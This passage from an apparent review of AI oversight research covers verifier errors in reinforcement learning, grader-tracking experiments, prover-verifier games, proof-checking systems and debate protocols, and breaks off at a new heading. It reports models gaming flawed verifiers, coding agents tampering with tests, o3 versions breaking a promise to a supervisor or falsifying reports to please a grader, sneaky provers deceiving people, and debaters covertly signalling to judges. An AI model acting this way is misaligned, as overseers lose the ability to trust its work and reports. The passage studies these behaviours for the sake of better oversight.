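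Other studies in Gupta and Joshi's review found less tolerance. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on competition mathematics when scores were reversed on 40% of questions, against 75.9% with correct scores, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed. Results from Qwen models also need some caution, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on the same benchmark with completely random rewards. The test problems may have been in its training data, since it could reconstruct more than half of them from their first 60%. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model.

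### Errors that a model can learn

If a verifier wrongly accepts a random 20% of invalid answers, the model can't learn to exploit the errors, because no feature distinguishes the invalid answers it accepts from those it rejects. Real verifiers tend to make the same mistake whenever an answer has a certain feature, and a model can learn to produce that feature.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this with decimal addition and subtraction, where a program can always compute the right answer. They added one flaw at a time to a perfect verifier and trained small models against each version. One flawed verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", and another accepted any containing "python". Gupta and Joshi report final accuracy of 85.6% with the perfect verifier, 64.3% with the "Certainly" flaw and 0.6% with the "python" flaw.

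The two words had different effects because they came with different kinds of answers. Models that learned to use "Certainly" put it before ordinary, mostly correct arithmetic. Every answer then earned full marks, so improving further earned no extra reward. Models that learned to use "python" wrote Python code that they couldn't run and then made up a result. Egashira and colleagues could partly predict the outcome from how often a phrase appeared before training and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. Phrases that came with worse answers led to collapse if they were frequent and usually disappeared if they were rare.

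The verifier's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how well the trained models performed. Another flawed verifier accepted any answer within a certain distance of the right one, and training against it stalled after about 50 steps. The researchers then narrowed the flaw so that the verifier accepted near misses on only one side, such as answers that were too high. This verifier made fewer mistakes at the start, but the models trained against it were worse, probably because they learned to overestimate or underestimate.

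Even extreme false rejections were less harmful. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. OLMo, another open model, learned to add repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both models took longer than normal, but neither collapsed. If developers have to choose between the two kinds of error in training, they should therefore usually prefer a verifier that rejects too many valid answers, as long as it still accepts some of every kind that matters.

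Models also learn to exploit verifier flaws that researchers didn't introduce on purpose. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a language model served as the verifier and tended to accept anything that opened like reasoning. After training, 94% of the generator's outputs consisted of the phrase "Thought Process:". In another, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly because the generator learned to give empty answers, which the judge accepted. Process reward models were vulnerable too. Training a small model against one lowered its accuracy on grade-school problems from 71% to 31%.

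Errors that the verifier accepts can be hard to notice during training because the verifier's scores look excellent. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows mathematically that the information available during training is generally not enough to detect these errors, so someone has to audit some of the outputs by other means. In the paper's experiments, auditing only part of the output was enough to reduce accepted errors and increase correct answers.

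How much auditing a developer needs depends on the verifier's flaw. Egashira and colleagues replaced the flawed verifier with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect verifier on every tenth training step prevented most of the stalling, but preventing collapse required using it on every second step. Their training runs produced 256 answers per step for 500 steps, so auditing every second step requires 64,000 correct verdicts. That takes almost no effort for arithmetic, but if each verdict took an expert 2.5 hours, as in Hard2Verify, it would take 160,000 hours. Audits that target suspicious outputs should need far fewer verdicts, but developers would have to know which outputs look suspicious.

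### Four verifiers for coding agents

*The Verification Horizon* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team dealt with these problems when training coding agents. The team used four kinds of verifier, each for a different kind of task, so the results don't show how the verifiers compare.

| Verifier | Work it judged | What went wrong | What the team did |
|---|---|---|---|
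| Test suite | Bug fixes in existing software | Agents looked up the original fix or tampered with the tests | Added a monitor that penalized shortcuts |
| Model with a checklist, reading code and screenshots | Web pages | Models wrote longer code to raise their scores | Had the judge operate the page in a browser |
| Users' replies to a coding assistant | Everyday programming | 77% of replies were neutral and only 3.5% positive | Trained on the passages that users approved or rejected |
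| AI agent that inspects a whole project | New programs written from a description | The agent skipped tests, repaired the code before grading it or excused its failures | Gave the agent more specific instructions |

The test suites produced the clearest evidence of harm. Without the monitor, the pass rate could stay high late in training while a growing share of passes came from shortcuts. Even after the team removed later commits from the project histories and cut off network access where a task didn't need it, agents retrieved existing solutions in 4.3% of attempts. Those attempts passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall.

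The monitor reads the record of each attempt, including commands, network access and edited files, and lowers the reward for suspicious steps. Another AI agent regularly reviews new attempts to find shortcuts that the monitor doesn't yet cover. Across three benchmarks, the share of tasks that the model passed with a detected shortcut fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share it passed without one rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. The monitor used in training also counted the shortcuts, so a pass that relied on a shortcut it couldn't detect would be counted as a pass without one.

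The agent that graded whole projects was harder to improve. It had to pick the best of up to four candidate projects, as judged by the original test suites. Better instructions raised its success rate from 57.9% to 67.4%, but a still more detailed version lowered it to 59.6%. A model trained on about 9,100 projects that this grader had approved scored 23.5, compared with 21.6 for one trained on the same number of randomly chosen projects. Training on all 19,050 projects without any grading gave a slightly higher score of 24.8, but took more computation.

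The team concludes that no fixed verifier stays effective as the model improves, so developers have to keep updating the verifier. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that strong generators' mistakes are harder to catch. But the team compared its regularly updated monitor with no monitor at all, not with a fixed one, so its results don't show how much the updates contributed.

Reddy M and Karmakar ran a more direct test on a small scale. When they trained a model against a fixed reward model, the reward rose while the share of the trained model's code that worked fell by 90%. When they instead kept updating the reward model on real test results for 10% of the outputs, the trained model's real results were six times as good as with the fixed reward model. Updating on another language model's judgments, at the same budget, worked less well. Updates therefore seem to help most when they add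 correct verdicts from outside, which are harder to get when nobody can run the code.

### Learning what the grader wants

In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the models found a high-scoring phrase by chance. A more capable model could instead predict what its grader will accept and aim for that. As long as the grader rewards proper work, such a model behaves exactly like one whose goal is to do the task properly, so evaluators can't distinguish the two by testing whether their outputs are good.

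In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior changes with its beliefs about what the grader rewards. To change those beliefs, they trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. The documents might describe a grader that prefers single quotation marks in code and company leaders who prefer double ones. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped, then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks. If the model follows the grader rather than the company leaders, the first copy will use single quotation marks and the second will use double ones.

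The documents have to describe a conflict between the grader's preference and someone else's. In early trials that described only one party's preference, models assumed that everyone else shared it, so following the grader looked the same as pleasing the user. The researchers also avoided stating the grader's preference directly in the prompt, because a capable model may recognize that as a test.

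The study applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run for capability that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more strongly with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders and a fictional European law. When the documents described a conflict between two of these other parties, the models' preference changed little over the run, so the shift toward the grader was not just a result of later versions absorbing the documents better.

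In the most worrying test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking that promise. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty. The rate was 9% when they described a grader that rewarded honesty and leaders who wanted the task finished. For the early version, the rates were 40% and 24%. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

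Training that rewards cheating seems to make models respond more to what they believe about the grader. One test used a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on programming tasks, where it learned to cheat by editing the test files. Changing this model's beliefs about the grader shifted its choice of coding style by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model. With Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

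This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to its grader, but it comes from one training run, mostly short tasks, and versions of o3 that OpenAI never released as products. Training on invented documents may also change a model in other ways. If the method shows no effect in a future model, that model may not be reward-seeking, but it may also have failed to absorb the documents or detected that someone had tampered with its beliefs.

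A model's good record under a reliable verifier is therefore weaker evidence for overseers than it looks, because it may show only that the model knows what the verifier checks. The same model could behave quite differently on work it believes the verifier can't judge.

### Training a model to be easy to check

A developer can reward the generator for work that a weak verifier can check, as well as trying to make the verifier harder to fool. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, tried this with grade-school math problems and models of different sizes from the GPT-4 family. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a small one, the verifier, estimates whether each solution is correct. The prover's goal is to convince the verifier, using correct solutions when it plays the "helpful" role and wrong ones when it plays the "sneaky"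 role.

Each round has two steps:

1. The researchers train the verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using a mix of solutions by provers from earlier rounds. An answer key determines which are correct.
2. They train the prover against the new verifier. A solution that fits the prover's role always earns more than one that doesn't, and among those that fit, more convincing ones earn more.

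The sneaky prover then finds the new verifier's weaknesses, and its solutions become training data for the next verifier. This process repeats. In an idealized version of the game, the equilibrium verifier accepts every solution from the helpful prover, and no sneaky prover can fool it. Real models only approximate this equilibrium, so the researchers measured how close the models came.

Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, even with kinds of attack that weren't in its training. People with limited time also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, though they had played no part in the training. Solutions that were easier for a small model to check were therefore also easier for people to check. By contrast, when Kirchner and colleagues trained a model only to get the right answer, it became very accurate but wrote solutions that people found hard to evaluate.

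The helpful prover solved more problems than the model it started from, but fewer than the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax". The gap narrowed in later rounds but didn't close.

The training also made the sneaky prover better at deceiving people, who became worse at judging its solutions over successive rounds because its mistakes became subtler. A developer can refuse to deploy the sneaky role, but the result shows that people's ability to check solutions did not keep up with a model trained to deceive. The method also needs an answer key, so its use on unsolved problems would depend on what the models learned from solved ones carrying over.

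A more recent experiment in Gupta and Joshi's review used part of the same idea: researchers searched for short strings of text that made judges accept wrong answers, then trained the judges to reject them. This prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judges. But a new search found other strings that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time, so one round of this training is unlikely to be enough.

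Whether legibility is worth a loss of accuracy depends on who checks the solutions. Suppose an expert reads every solution, and legibility training lowers the share of valid ones from 80% to 70%. The training saves expert time per valid result only if it cuts the checking time per solution by more than an eighth.

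## Does splitting reasoning into small pieces make it cheaper to check?

Legibility training is meant to make a whole solution easier to check. Another approach, called decomposition, divides the solution so that a judge who can't assess all of it can still assess each part.

Splitting an argument into modules can greatly reduce the number of possible conflicts a checker has to consider. A 200-step argument has 19,900 pairs of steps that could conflict. Suppose the author divides it into ten modules of 20 steps, each with a stated conclusion. Each module has 190 pairs of steps, and the ten conclusions add 45 pairs, for a total of 1,945, about a tenth as many. But this works only if the modules affect each other solely through their stated conclusions. If step 150 contradicts something that the author assumed in step 12 and never wrote into a conclusion, someone checking either module alone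 won't see the conflict.

### Amplification, step labels and critiques

Iterated amplification, a method from Christiano and colleagues, splits questions into smaller ones to create training data. The person splitting a question about a hundred-page design document, for example, may not need to read all of it and could look at small parts as needed. To save more labor, the researchers trained a second model to imitate the person's choices and used it to produce most of the training data.

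On the toy tasks, learning how to split the questions took tens of thousands of examples, while learning the tasks directly from correct answers took tens of millions. If experts had to supply the examples, splitting would greatly reduce their work, though it takes about twice as much computation per question. But a hand-written program did the splitting, so the experiments don't show that people can split real tasks this way. Christiano and colleagues also acknowledge that solving the pieces of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient than considering the problem as a whole.

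In process supervision, people label each step of a model's reasoning, and the labels are used to train a verifier. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) reports that in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman and colleagues, 2023), this worked better than labeling only final outcomes. The drawback is the time people spend labeling. Where an answer key exists, a program can label final answers with almost no human work. At the 16 minutes per step that Hard2Verify required, 100,000 step labels would take about 27,000 expert hours, although steps in easier problems take much less time.

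Another way to divide the work is for a model to write critiques pointing out possible flaws and for a person to decide whether each one is real. The self-critiquing models of Saunders and colleagues (2022) and CriticGPT (McAleese and colleagues, 2024) work this way. This relies on errors being easier to confirm than to find, which seems to be true for models too. Nie and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models often failed to locate a reasoning error but could correct it once told where it was.

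### How OSVerify divides a check

OSVerify, which Nie and colleagues released in October 2026, combines splitting with critiques and uses models for every part of the job:

1. A model splits the solution in two at a suitable point, then splits each half again. It stops at a set depth, or earlier if a part is too simple to divide. In the main tests this produced up to four small parts, as well as the two halves and the whole solution.
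2. An error proposer examines the whole solution and then each part, and lists possible errors. It can always see the full solution but concentrates on one part at a time. For each error, it has to identify the claim at fault and explain why the mistake would undermine the solution.
3. A validator takes one proposed error at a time and labels it as not real, minor or substantial. It does this 16 times for each error.
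4. The system counts how many times the validator called each error substantial. If the highest count reaches a threshold, the system rejects the solution.

The proposer is designed to miss as little as possible, so it raises many false alarms, which the validator is meant to remove. Developers can then improve either part separately.

Nie and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b judge solutions to research-level problems and proposed errors in such solutions, to test whether the errors are easier to judge. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen bad item a higher rejection score than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The model scored 0.68 on whole solutions and 0.90 on proposed errors.

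The comparison makes the second task look somewhat easier than it is. Human labels determined which solutions were valid, but another model, GPT-6 Astra, determined which proposed errors were substantial. The 0.90 is good evidence that the validator's half of the job is manageable, but it also excludes every error the proposer missed, and the system can't reject a solution for those errors.

The complete system still did much better than voting. OSVerify rejected 70.4% of invalid Putnam solutions, or 89.6% with a trained validator, while voting rejected 38.4%. The researchers trained the validator on 1,687 proposed errors, which they labeled automatically with the help of reference solutions, so no expert had to read them. Training didn't help on Hard2Verify, because the untrained validator already confirmed nearly all the errors the proposer found.

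Nie and colleagues set those thresholds using the test problems, so they also ran a test with the threshold set on 100 other valid Putnam solutions, again aiming for at most 5% false rejections. OSVerify, without training, rejected 45 of the 58 invalid solutions and 2 of the 50 valid ones. Voting rejected none, because at least two of the 100 valid solutions had received 16 votes out of 16 against them, which left no safe threshold.

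Extra computation doesn't explain OSVerify's advantage either. When both methods used about 128,000 tokens per Putnam solution, with the threshold again chosen on the test problems, voting rejected 41.4% of invalid solutions and OSVerify rejected 86.2%. But OSVerify still requires a lot of computation. On Hard2Verify, it used roughly 187,000 tokens per solution, about half of them for validation and more than a quarter for deciding where to split the reasoning.

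### OSVerify on research papers

The 11 OpenAI preprints are probably the best evidence that the method works on research, because OpenAI's own models had missed the mistakes that OSVerify found. But the preprints' main conclusions still held, so someone who knew the subject had to judge how much each mistake mattered.

Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes another case, in which a mathematician used AI to write a proof of a conjecture from 2022. One model drafted the proof, another reviewed it, and OSVerify then found a major error. After a repair, three more AI reviews found no errors, but OSVerify found a second one that broke the proof.

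Liu helped develop OSVerify and presumably chose examples that show it at its best. The examples also don't show how many false alarms the experts had to read, so we can't calculate how much expert time the system saved. Liu estimates that checking a paper usually takes one to five hours and less than a tenth of a weekly subscription quota. That is worth it if it saves an expert from spending days on a broken proof.

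### Splitting alone is not enough

OSVerify does several things besides splitting, so its success doesn't show that smaller pieces are easier to judge. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) tested splitting more directly in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*. They had GPT-5.4 mini check the Hard2Verify solutions one step at a time, with the rest of the solution visible. This took about 56 calls per solution to catch as many wrong steps as a single call on the whole solution, though it raised fewer false alarms.

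When the model saw only the problem and one step, it did even worse. A step such as "so $x$ must be even" is impossible to judge without knowing what came before.

Rewriting the argument first worked better. In pseudo-formalization, a model rewrites the proof as a set of modules, each with its premises, conclusion and proof in ordinary mathematical language. A verifier then checks whether each module's proof establishes its conclusion, assuming the modules it relies on are correct. In a final call, the model reviews the verifier's objections and decides which are valid.

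One of the solutions shows why this helps. An early part proved that a set can't contain both a number $d$ and its negative $-d$. A later part treated this as proof that all nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. The set $\{1, -2\}$ satisfies the first statement but not the second. A reader of a long solution may not remember exactly what the earlier part proved, but in a module the earlier result appears next to the proof that misuses it.

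After eight runs on Hard2Verify, pseudo-formalization and ordinary whole-solution checking both caught around 90% of the wrong steps, but pseudo-formalization wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof. On a small set of research-level proofs, a single run of pseudo-formalization found 66% of the 24 known errors, compared with 54% for whole-solution checking, a difference of about three errors. On 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected a mistake, both methods missed roughly 40% of the known errors even after eight runs.

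Pseudo-formalization also works well with OSVerify's validator. When Nie and colleagues used pseudo-formalization to propose errors and OSVerify's validator to check them, the system rejected 94.4% of invalid Hard2Verify solutions at a 5% false rejection rate. OSVerify with its usual proposer rejected 84.7%.

### Certifying an answer step by step

The Theoria system (Saldivar and Slivinski, 2026) is stricter about what the rewritten argument must contain. It turns a solution into a series of states, each listing what the argument has established so far. Every change from one state to the next needs a justification, which can be a citation, a computation or a fact stated in the problem. Model judges decide whether the justification covers the whole change. If they accept every step, Theoria certifies the answer. Otherwise, it tries to repair the argument or declines to answer. The system can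 also overrule objections as pedantic, or accept a missing premise as a standard convention if it records the premise.

In November 2026, Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, a team that included both of Theoria's creators, tested Theoria on small open models in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* In the main test, on 100 GPQA science questions, the solver's first answer was right 56.3% of the time. Of the answers that Theoria certified, 87.6% were right, but it certified an answer in only 35% of attempts.

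The gain was even larger on AIME competition problems, where 94.7% of certified answers were right, but that figure is based on just 19 certifications in 90 attempts. On easier problems, where the solver was already right at least 93% of the time, Theoria improved precision by at most 5 percentage points and reduced coverage by 13 to 27 points.

Theoria produced about 8.5 times as many output tokens per GPQA question as the solver needed for one answer. Gupta and colleagues therefore compared it with a much simpler method with the same output budget, which generates eight answers and accepts only if all eight agree. This method also answered 35% of the questions, and 82.9% of its answers were right. Theoria's accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher, which is well within the margin of error (8.2 points lower to 18.5 points higher).

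The comparison looks worse for Theoria when input tokens are included, because its judges process so much text. Counting both input and output, Theoria used about 19 times as many tokens as a single answer. Voting over 30 answers per question used about 1.6 times Theoria's total tokens and reached 92.7% precision at 41% coverage. For questions with short answers, there is little reason to use step-by-step certification unless someone needs the argument itself.

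Theoria's low coverage doesn't show that its judges are strict, because many solutions never reach a judge. In a separate diagnostic run with a weaker configuration, 88 of 100 problems ran to completion. Of those, 52 ended before judging because the model couldn't write the argument in the required format, and another 15 ended because the model that rewrites solutions rejected the solution before judging. A user who sees that Theoria declined to answer therefore learns very little about whether the answer was wrong. Better models should help, since replacing only the rewriting model in other runs raised coverage from 14.5% to 30%.

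The certified arguments were also less reliable than the certified answers. Gupta and colleagues gave the arguments, without the answer key, to two stronger models from outside the system. These auditors accepted between 61% and 68% of the arguments, depending on how the researchers combined their verdicts. In 25 of the 105 certified cases, the answer was right but the auditor that reviewed all 105 rejected the argument. Some of these rejections may be mistakes, because the auditors saw only a shortened version of each argument and no person checked their verdicts. Still, this acceptance rate is poor for a system whose main advantage over voting is that it produces an argument people can inspect.

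### Problems that checking the pieces can miss

Authors often rely on unstated premises. For example, dividing both sides of an equation by $x$ assumes that $x$ isn't zero. Someone who checks only that step may assume that an earlier step ruled out zero, and those checking the other steps have no reason to verify this.

Theoria's format is meant to expose such premises, and it seems to help. Saldivar and Slivinski planted one error in each of 95 proofs and had GPT-5.5 look for the errors, either step by step in Theoria's format or in the proof as a whole. It caught 29 of 32 hidden premises with the format and 20 without it. The format made no difference for arithmetic mistakes, circular reasoning or misapplied theorems. But a model wrote the planted errors, and they weren't tailored to fool these particular judges. On real exam questions, Theoria was no more precise at the same coverage than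 a judge that rated each answer as a whole.

Once a premise is exposed, someone also has to decide whether it is acceptable. In the GPQA test, 96.3% of the answers Theoria certified without adding a convention were right, compared with 78.4% of those it certified with one added. The two groups contain different questions, so the conventions may not have caused the difference. But anyone relying on the second group should probably read the conventions first, which adds to the work of checking.

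Splitting a proof can introduce errors. A model that rewrites the proof may repair a gap, so that the checker approves a better proof than the one the author wrote. It can also add a mistake. Barkallah and colleagues told the model not to repair anything and compared each module with the original. Skipping this comparison reduced the cost by about a quarter and made the results only slightly worse. The final review of objections mattered much more. When the researchers accepted every objection to a module without this review, the method did worse than judging the whole solution.

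A misreading at the start is harder to catch. If the rewritten problem has "at least" where the original had "at most", every later step can be valid, but the solution will be to the wrong problem. The meaning of a term can also drift over many steps without changing noticeably in any one of them.

Finally, the steps may all be valid and still not prove the result. Balcan and colleagues point out that checking whether each step follows doesn't show that the argument is progressing toward an answer. Approximations that may be acceptable in any one step can also compound. If ten steps in a calculation each overstate a quantity by 2%, the final figure is about 22% too high.

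Hard2Verify contains a real example. Nie and colleagues rechecked the 42 solutions in which the expert annotators had accepted every step, and found that five were invalid. Four contained a false step. The fifth left out half of the proof, an upper bound that takes a full page in the official solution. A checker could go through every step in that solution without noticing the omission.

OSVerify tries to avoid this by also checking the solution as a whole for errors. That is reasonable for a solution of a few pages. But a very long argument is still too hard to check as a whole, unless a short outline shows how the conclusions of the parts combine to prove the result.

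### When splitting saves work

Splitting saves the most time on invalid work, because one confirmed error is enough to reject it. Suppose experts have 100 proofs, of which 10 are valid, and each takes 2.5 hours to read in full, for a total of 250 hours. Suppose also that a system like OSVerify raises a correct objection to 80 of the 90 invalid proofs and a false one to 5 of the valid ones, and that an expert needs 15 minutes to judge each objection. Judging the 85 objections takes about 21 hours. The experts then have to read the 10 invalid proofs without an objection and all 10 valid ones, which takes another 50 hours. The total is about 71 hours, and no valid proof is rejected. The real saving would be smaller, since experts working without the system could also stop reading a bad proof once they found a fatal error.

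Splitting can also greatly reduce how much a model has to generate. If a model gets each step right 20% of the time, it will write a correct 20-step argument about once in 95 trillion attempts. With a perfect check on each step, it could retry each one until it passed, which would take about 100 step attempts in total. Balcan and colleagues prove that learned verifiers can provide this kind of improvement under certain conditions. But the verifier has to be very accurate. If it accepted even 1% of wrong steps, about 4% of the accepted steps would be wrong, and only 46% of the finished arguments would be valid.

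Much of the checking may go to steps that nobody uses. Liu describes Pharos, a system of AI agents that builds proofs from small results and verifies each one before relying on it. In one run of about 20 hours, it verified 273 results and used four of them in the final proof. This helps the experts, who only have to read the final proof, but it takes far more computation than checking that proof alone. Liu warns that using OSVerify as the verifier in Pharos may be very expensive.

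When the work is valid, splitting it often just spreads the same labor across more people, because no error ends the check early and someone has to approve every piece. If ten experts each spend 15 minutes on a tenth of a proof, they finish much sooner than one expert would, but they still use 2.5 hours of labor. They also need time to learn the context, and someone has to check that the pieces fit together. The total is lower only if the whole proof was hard to keep in mind, if several proofs share a piece that needs checking once, or if cheaper checkers can handle some of the pieces. It also helps if the author writes the proof in modules from the start. Barkallah and colleagues suggest training models to do this, which would avoid the work of rewriting and the errors it introduces.

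The cheaper checkers will usually be models, so how much expert time is saved depends on how far experts can trust a model's verdict on a single piece. Suppose a proof has one bad module out of ten, and the model misses 20% of bad modules. If the experts rely on the model alone, they accept one in five of these flawed proofs. If they also read two modules at random, they still have an 80% chance of not reading the bad one. They would do much better with a reliable way to find the module most worth reading.

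## Can debate and interactive proofs reduce the number of human judgments?

In the debates that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, an opposing AI model finds the part most worth reading. The human judge only has to settle the point on which the two models end up disagreeing, rather than solve the problem.

### Why an opponent helps

There may be no short proof that a Sudoku has no solution, but a debate between two models may let the judge decide without one. If one model claims that the puzzle has no solution, its opponent can win by giving a solution, which the judge can quickly check. If the opponent gives none, the claim is probably true, provided the opponent is good at Sudoku and tries to win.

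Longer exchanges can settle harder questions. Suppose a model claims that White can force a win from a certain chess position. No single sequence of moves proves this, because Black could have played differently. In a debate, one model plays White, the other plays Black, and the judge only has to recognize checkmate. If $c_1, c_2, \dots$ are the debaters' alternating moves, the claim is:

$$\exists c_1 \; \forall c_2 \; \exists c_3 \cdots \forall c_{2n} : \; V(x, c_1, \dots, c_{2n}) = 1$$

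Here $V$ is a fast check like the one in the definition of NP, but applied to the whole exchange. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) explains that the first debater has a winning strategy exactly when the claim is true. If longer questions can have longer debates, debate covers the class PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is larger than NP.

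This result assumes perfect play, and a game between two mediocre players is weak evidence about who should win from a position. Lechner and colleagues also doubt that AI's main advantage over people will be raw computation. Even a very intelligent AI is a computer, so it probably can't solve the hardest cases of such problems. Its advantage is more likely to come from having learned things that people haven't.

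### One step in a million

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how much of a debate the judge has to read. Their main technique is cross-examination:

1. One debater, Alice, writes out the result of every step in a computation.
2. The other, Bob, either accepts the computation or points to one step that doesn't follow from the steps it relies on.
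3. The judge checks that step and nothing else.

A circuit represents the computation as a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. If Alice's final answer is wrong, she must have given at least one gate the wrong output for its inputs. If she made no mistakes, any gate Bob picks will pass the check.

Identifying one gate among $s$ takes $\log_2(s)$ bits. The judge reads those bits, Alice's value for the gate, and her values for its two inputs:

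$$\text{bits read} \le \log_2(s) + 3$$

A circuit with about a million gates therefore needs 20 + 3 = 23 bits, and one with a billion needs 33. Suppose Bob points to gate 700,000, an AND gate for which Alice wrote inputs of 1 and 0 and an output of 1. The output should be 0, so Alice loses.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any problem debate can solve efficiently, the judge only needs to read an amount that grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. This is close to the best possible result, because if the answer depends on all $n$ bits of the input, the judge has to read at least $\log_2(n)$ bits. One debater can write out how a judge would reach a verdict from the full transcript, and the other can point to an error in that reasoning.

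Most of the 23 bits only specify where the judge should look, so the judge has just one judgment to make. At the 16 minutes per step that Hard2Verify required, experts would need about 53 hours to check every step of a 200-step argument, compared with 16 minutes to check one.

The bound doesn't account for how hard the judgment is. Checking a gate takes no thought, but checking a single step in a research proof may take hours. The bound also leaves out the debaters' work. Alice has to write a million values, and Bob has to find the wrong one. Everyone also has to agree in advance on what each step should compute, which is possible for a circuit but difficult for an argument in ordinary language.

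It also assumes that the judge makes no mistakes, and a dishonest opponent can exploit even rare ones. Suppose the judge would wrongly reject one valid step in 10,000. A valid argument with a million steps then contains about 100 steps the judge would reject, and Bob needs to find only one of them. The judge's average error rate is therefore a poor guide to how often the verdict will be wrong.

An honest opponent also has to find the flawed step. GPT-5 correctly identified the first wrong step in only 63% of the flawed Hard2Verify solutions, so as the opponent it would often have pointed the judge to the wrong step. Newer models are probably better at this.

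### Debaters with limited computing power

The 2018 theory allowed the debaters unlimited computing power. In 2023, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate, in which an honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computing power to beat a dishonest one with far more.

Their protocol treats human judgment as an oracle, a source of answers that the participants can query but not inspect. Since people don't always give the same answer, each answer has a probability. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, set out the protocol as follows:

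1. At each step of the computation, Alice states the probability that the next bit is 1. If the step is a human judgment, this is the probability that a person would say yes.
2. Alice and Bob jointly generate a random number that neither controls, and this decides the bit according to Alice's probability.
3. Bob can stop the debate at any step by claiming that Alice's probability is wrong.
4. The judge then collects many answers to that one question and compares their average with Alice's figure. If Bob never objects, Alice's result stands.

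This works only if small errors in the probabilities have a limited effect on the final result, and a constant $K$ measures how large that effect can be. The number of answers the judge needs depends on $K$, not on the length of the computation:

$$r = 192\,d^2 \log 100, \qquad d = \lceil 150K \rceil$$

Even if $K$ is 1, that is about 20 million answers to a single question. The constants in proofs like this are rarely as small as they could be, but the judge also has to detect an error of 1/600 in a probability, which takes a very large sample. If everyone would give the same answer, one judgment is enough, as in cross-examination. The method therefore saves human time mainly on questions where people almost always agree.

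Holland and colleagues also found that a correct verdict doesn't prevent a debater from influencing the judge in other ways. Alice can shift each probability slightly without losing, and over many steps these shifts can convey information about something other than the question under debate. Checking for persistent shifts in one direction reduces this influence but adds to the judge's work.

### Flaws that neither side can find

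Doubly-efficient debate requires an honest debater that can carry out the whole computation. But a model may know that a conclusion is false without being able to find the mistake in the argument for it. This is the obfuscated-arguments problem, which Barnes described in 2020.

Suppose Alice claims that a 2000-digit number is prime. She divides its possible factors into a thousand ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Bob knows the number isn't prime from a fast test that doesn't reveal any factors. At least one of Alice's claims must be false, but Bob can't tell which, and Alice may not know either. If Bob picks one at random, he will probably pick a true claim and lose. The judge could run the same fast test here, but many questions have no such shortcut.

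In prover–estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2025, Bob doesn't have to locate the flaw. Alice splits her claim into smaller ones, Bob estimates how likely each is to be true, and Alice has to challenge one of his estimates. If Bob doesn't know which claim is false, he can spread his doubt over all of them. But no one can reliably tell a claim that is 99.9% likely from one that is certain, so the protocol needs a stability assumption, which is that the conclusion doesn't depend on such small differences. Alice's argument about the prime number violates this assumption, because one false claim in a thousand overturns the conclusion.

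*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. After Alice splits her claim into smaller ones, Bob can either show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or pick one of the smaller claims to debate further. This protocol's guarantee holds for every individual question, while the one for prover–estimator debate holds only on average.

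In their example, Alice claims that a statistical assumption is justified because most of the relevant papers support it. Suppose she says that 66 of 99 papers do. If most papers don't support it, at most 49 do, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob has about a 26% chance of finding one of these errors if he checks one of the 66 papers at random, and about a 95% chance if he checks ten. If Alice had said that exactly 50 papers support the assumption, a single error could overturn her conclusion, so Bob would object that the argument is too sensitive.

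The saving is larger when the debate continues through several levels. If $\rho$ measures how sensitive the argument is at each level and the debate goes $d$ levels deep, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least:

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{d}}$$

In the example with two thirds support, $\rho$ is about 4. With three levels, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing the false claim in each debate, and each debate ends with one human judgment. About 190 debates, and so about 190 judgments, would give a 95% chance of exposing it, while judging every claim at the lowest level would take $99^3$, or about 970,000, judgments. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol that treats human judgment as an oracle can do much better on such arguments.

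A written proof is about as sensitive as an argument can be. If all 200 steps must be valid, then $\rho$ is 200, and picking at random is no better than spot-checking. The protocol also can't establish a true conclusion that 50 of 99 papers support, because Bob can object to the argument even though it is correct.

### One prover and random checks

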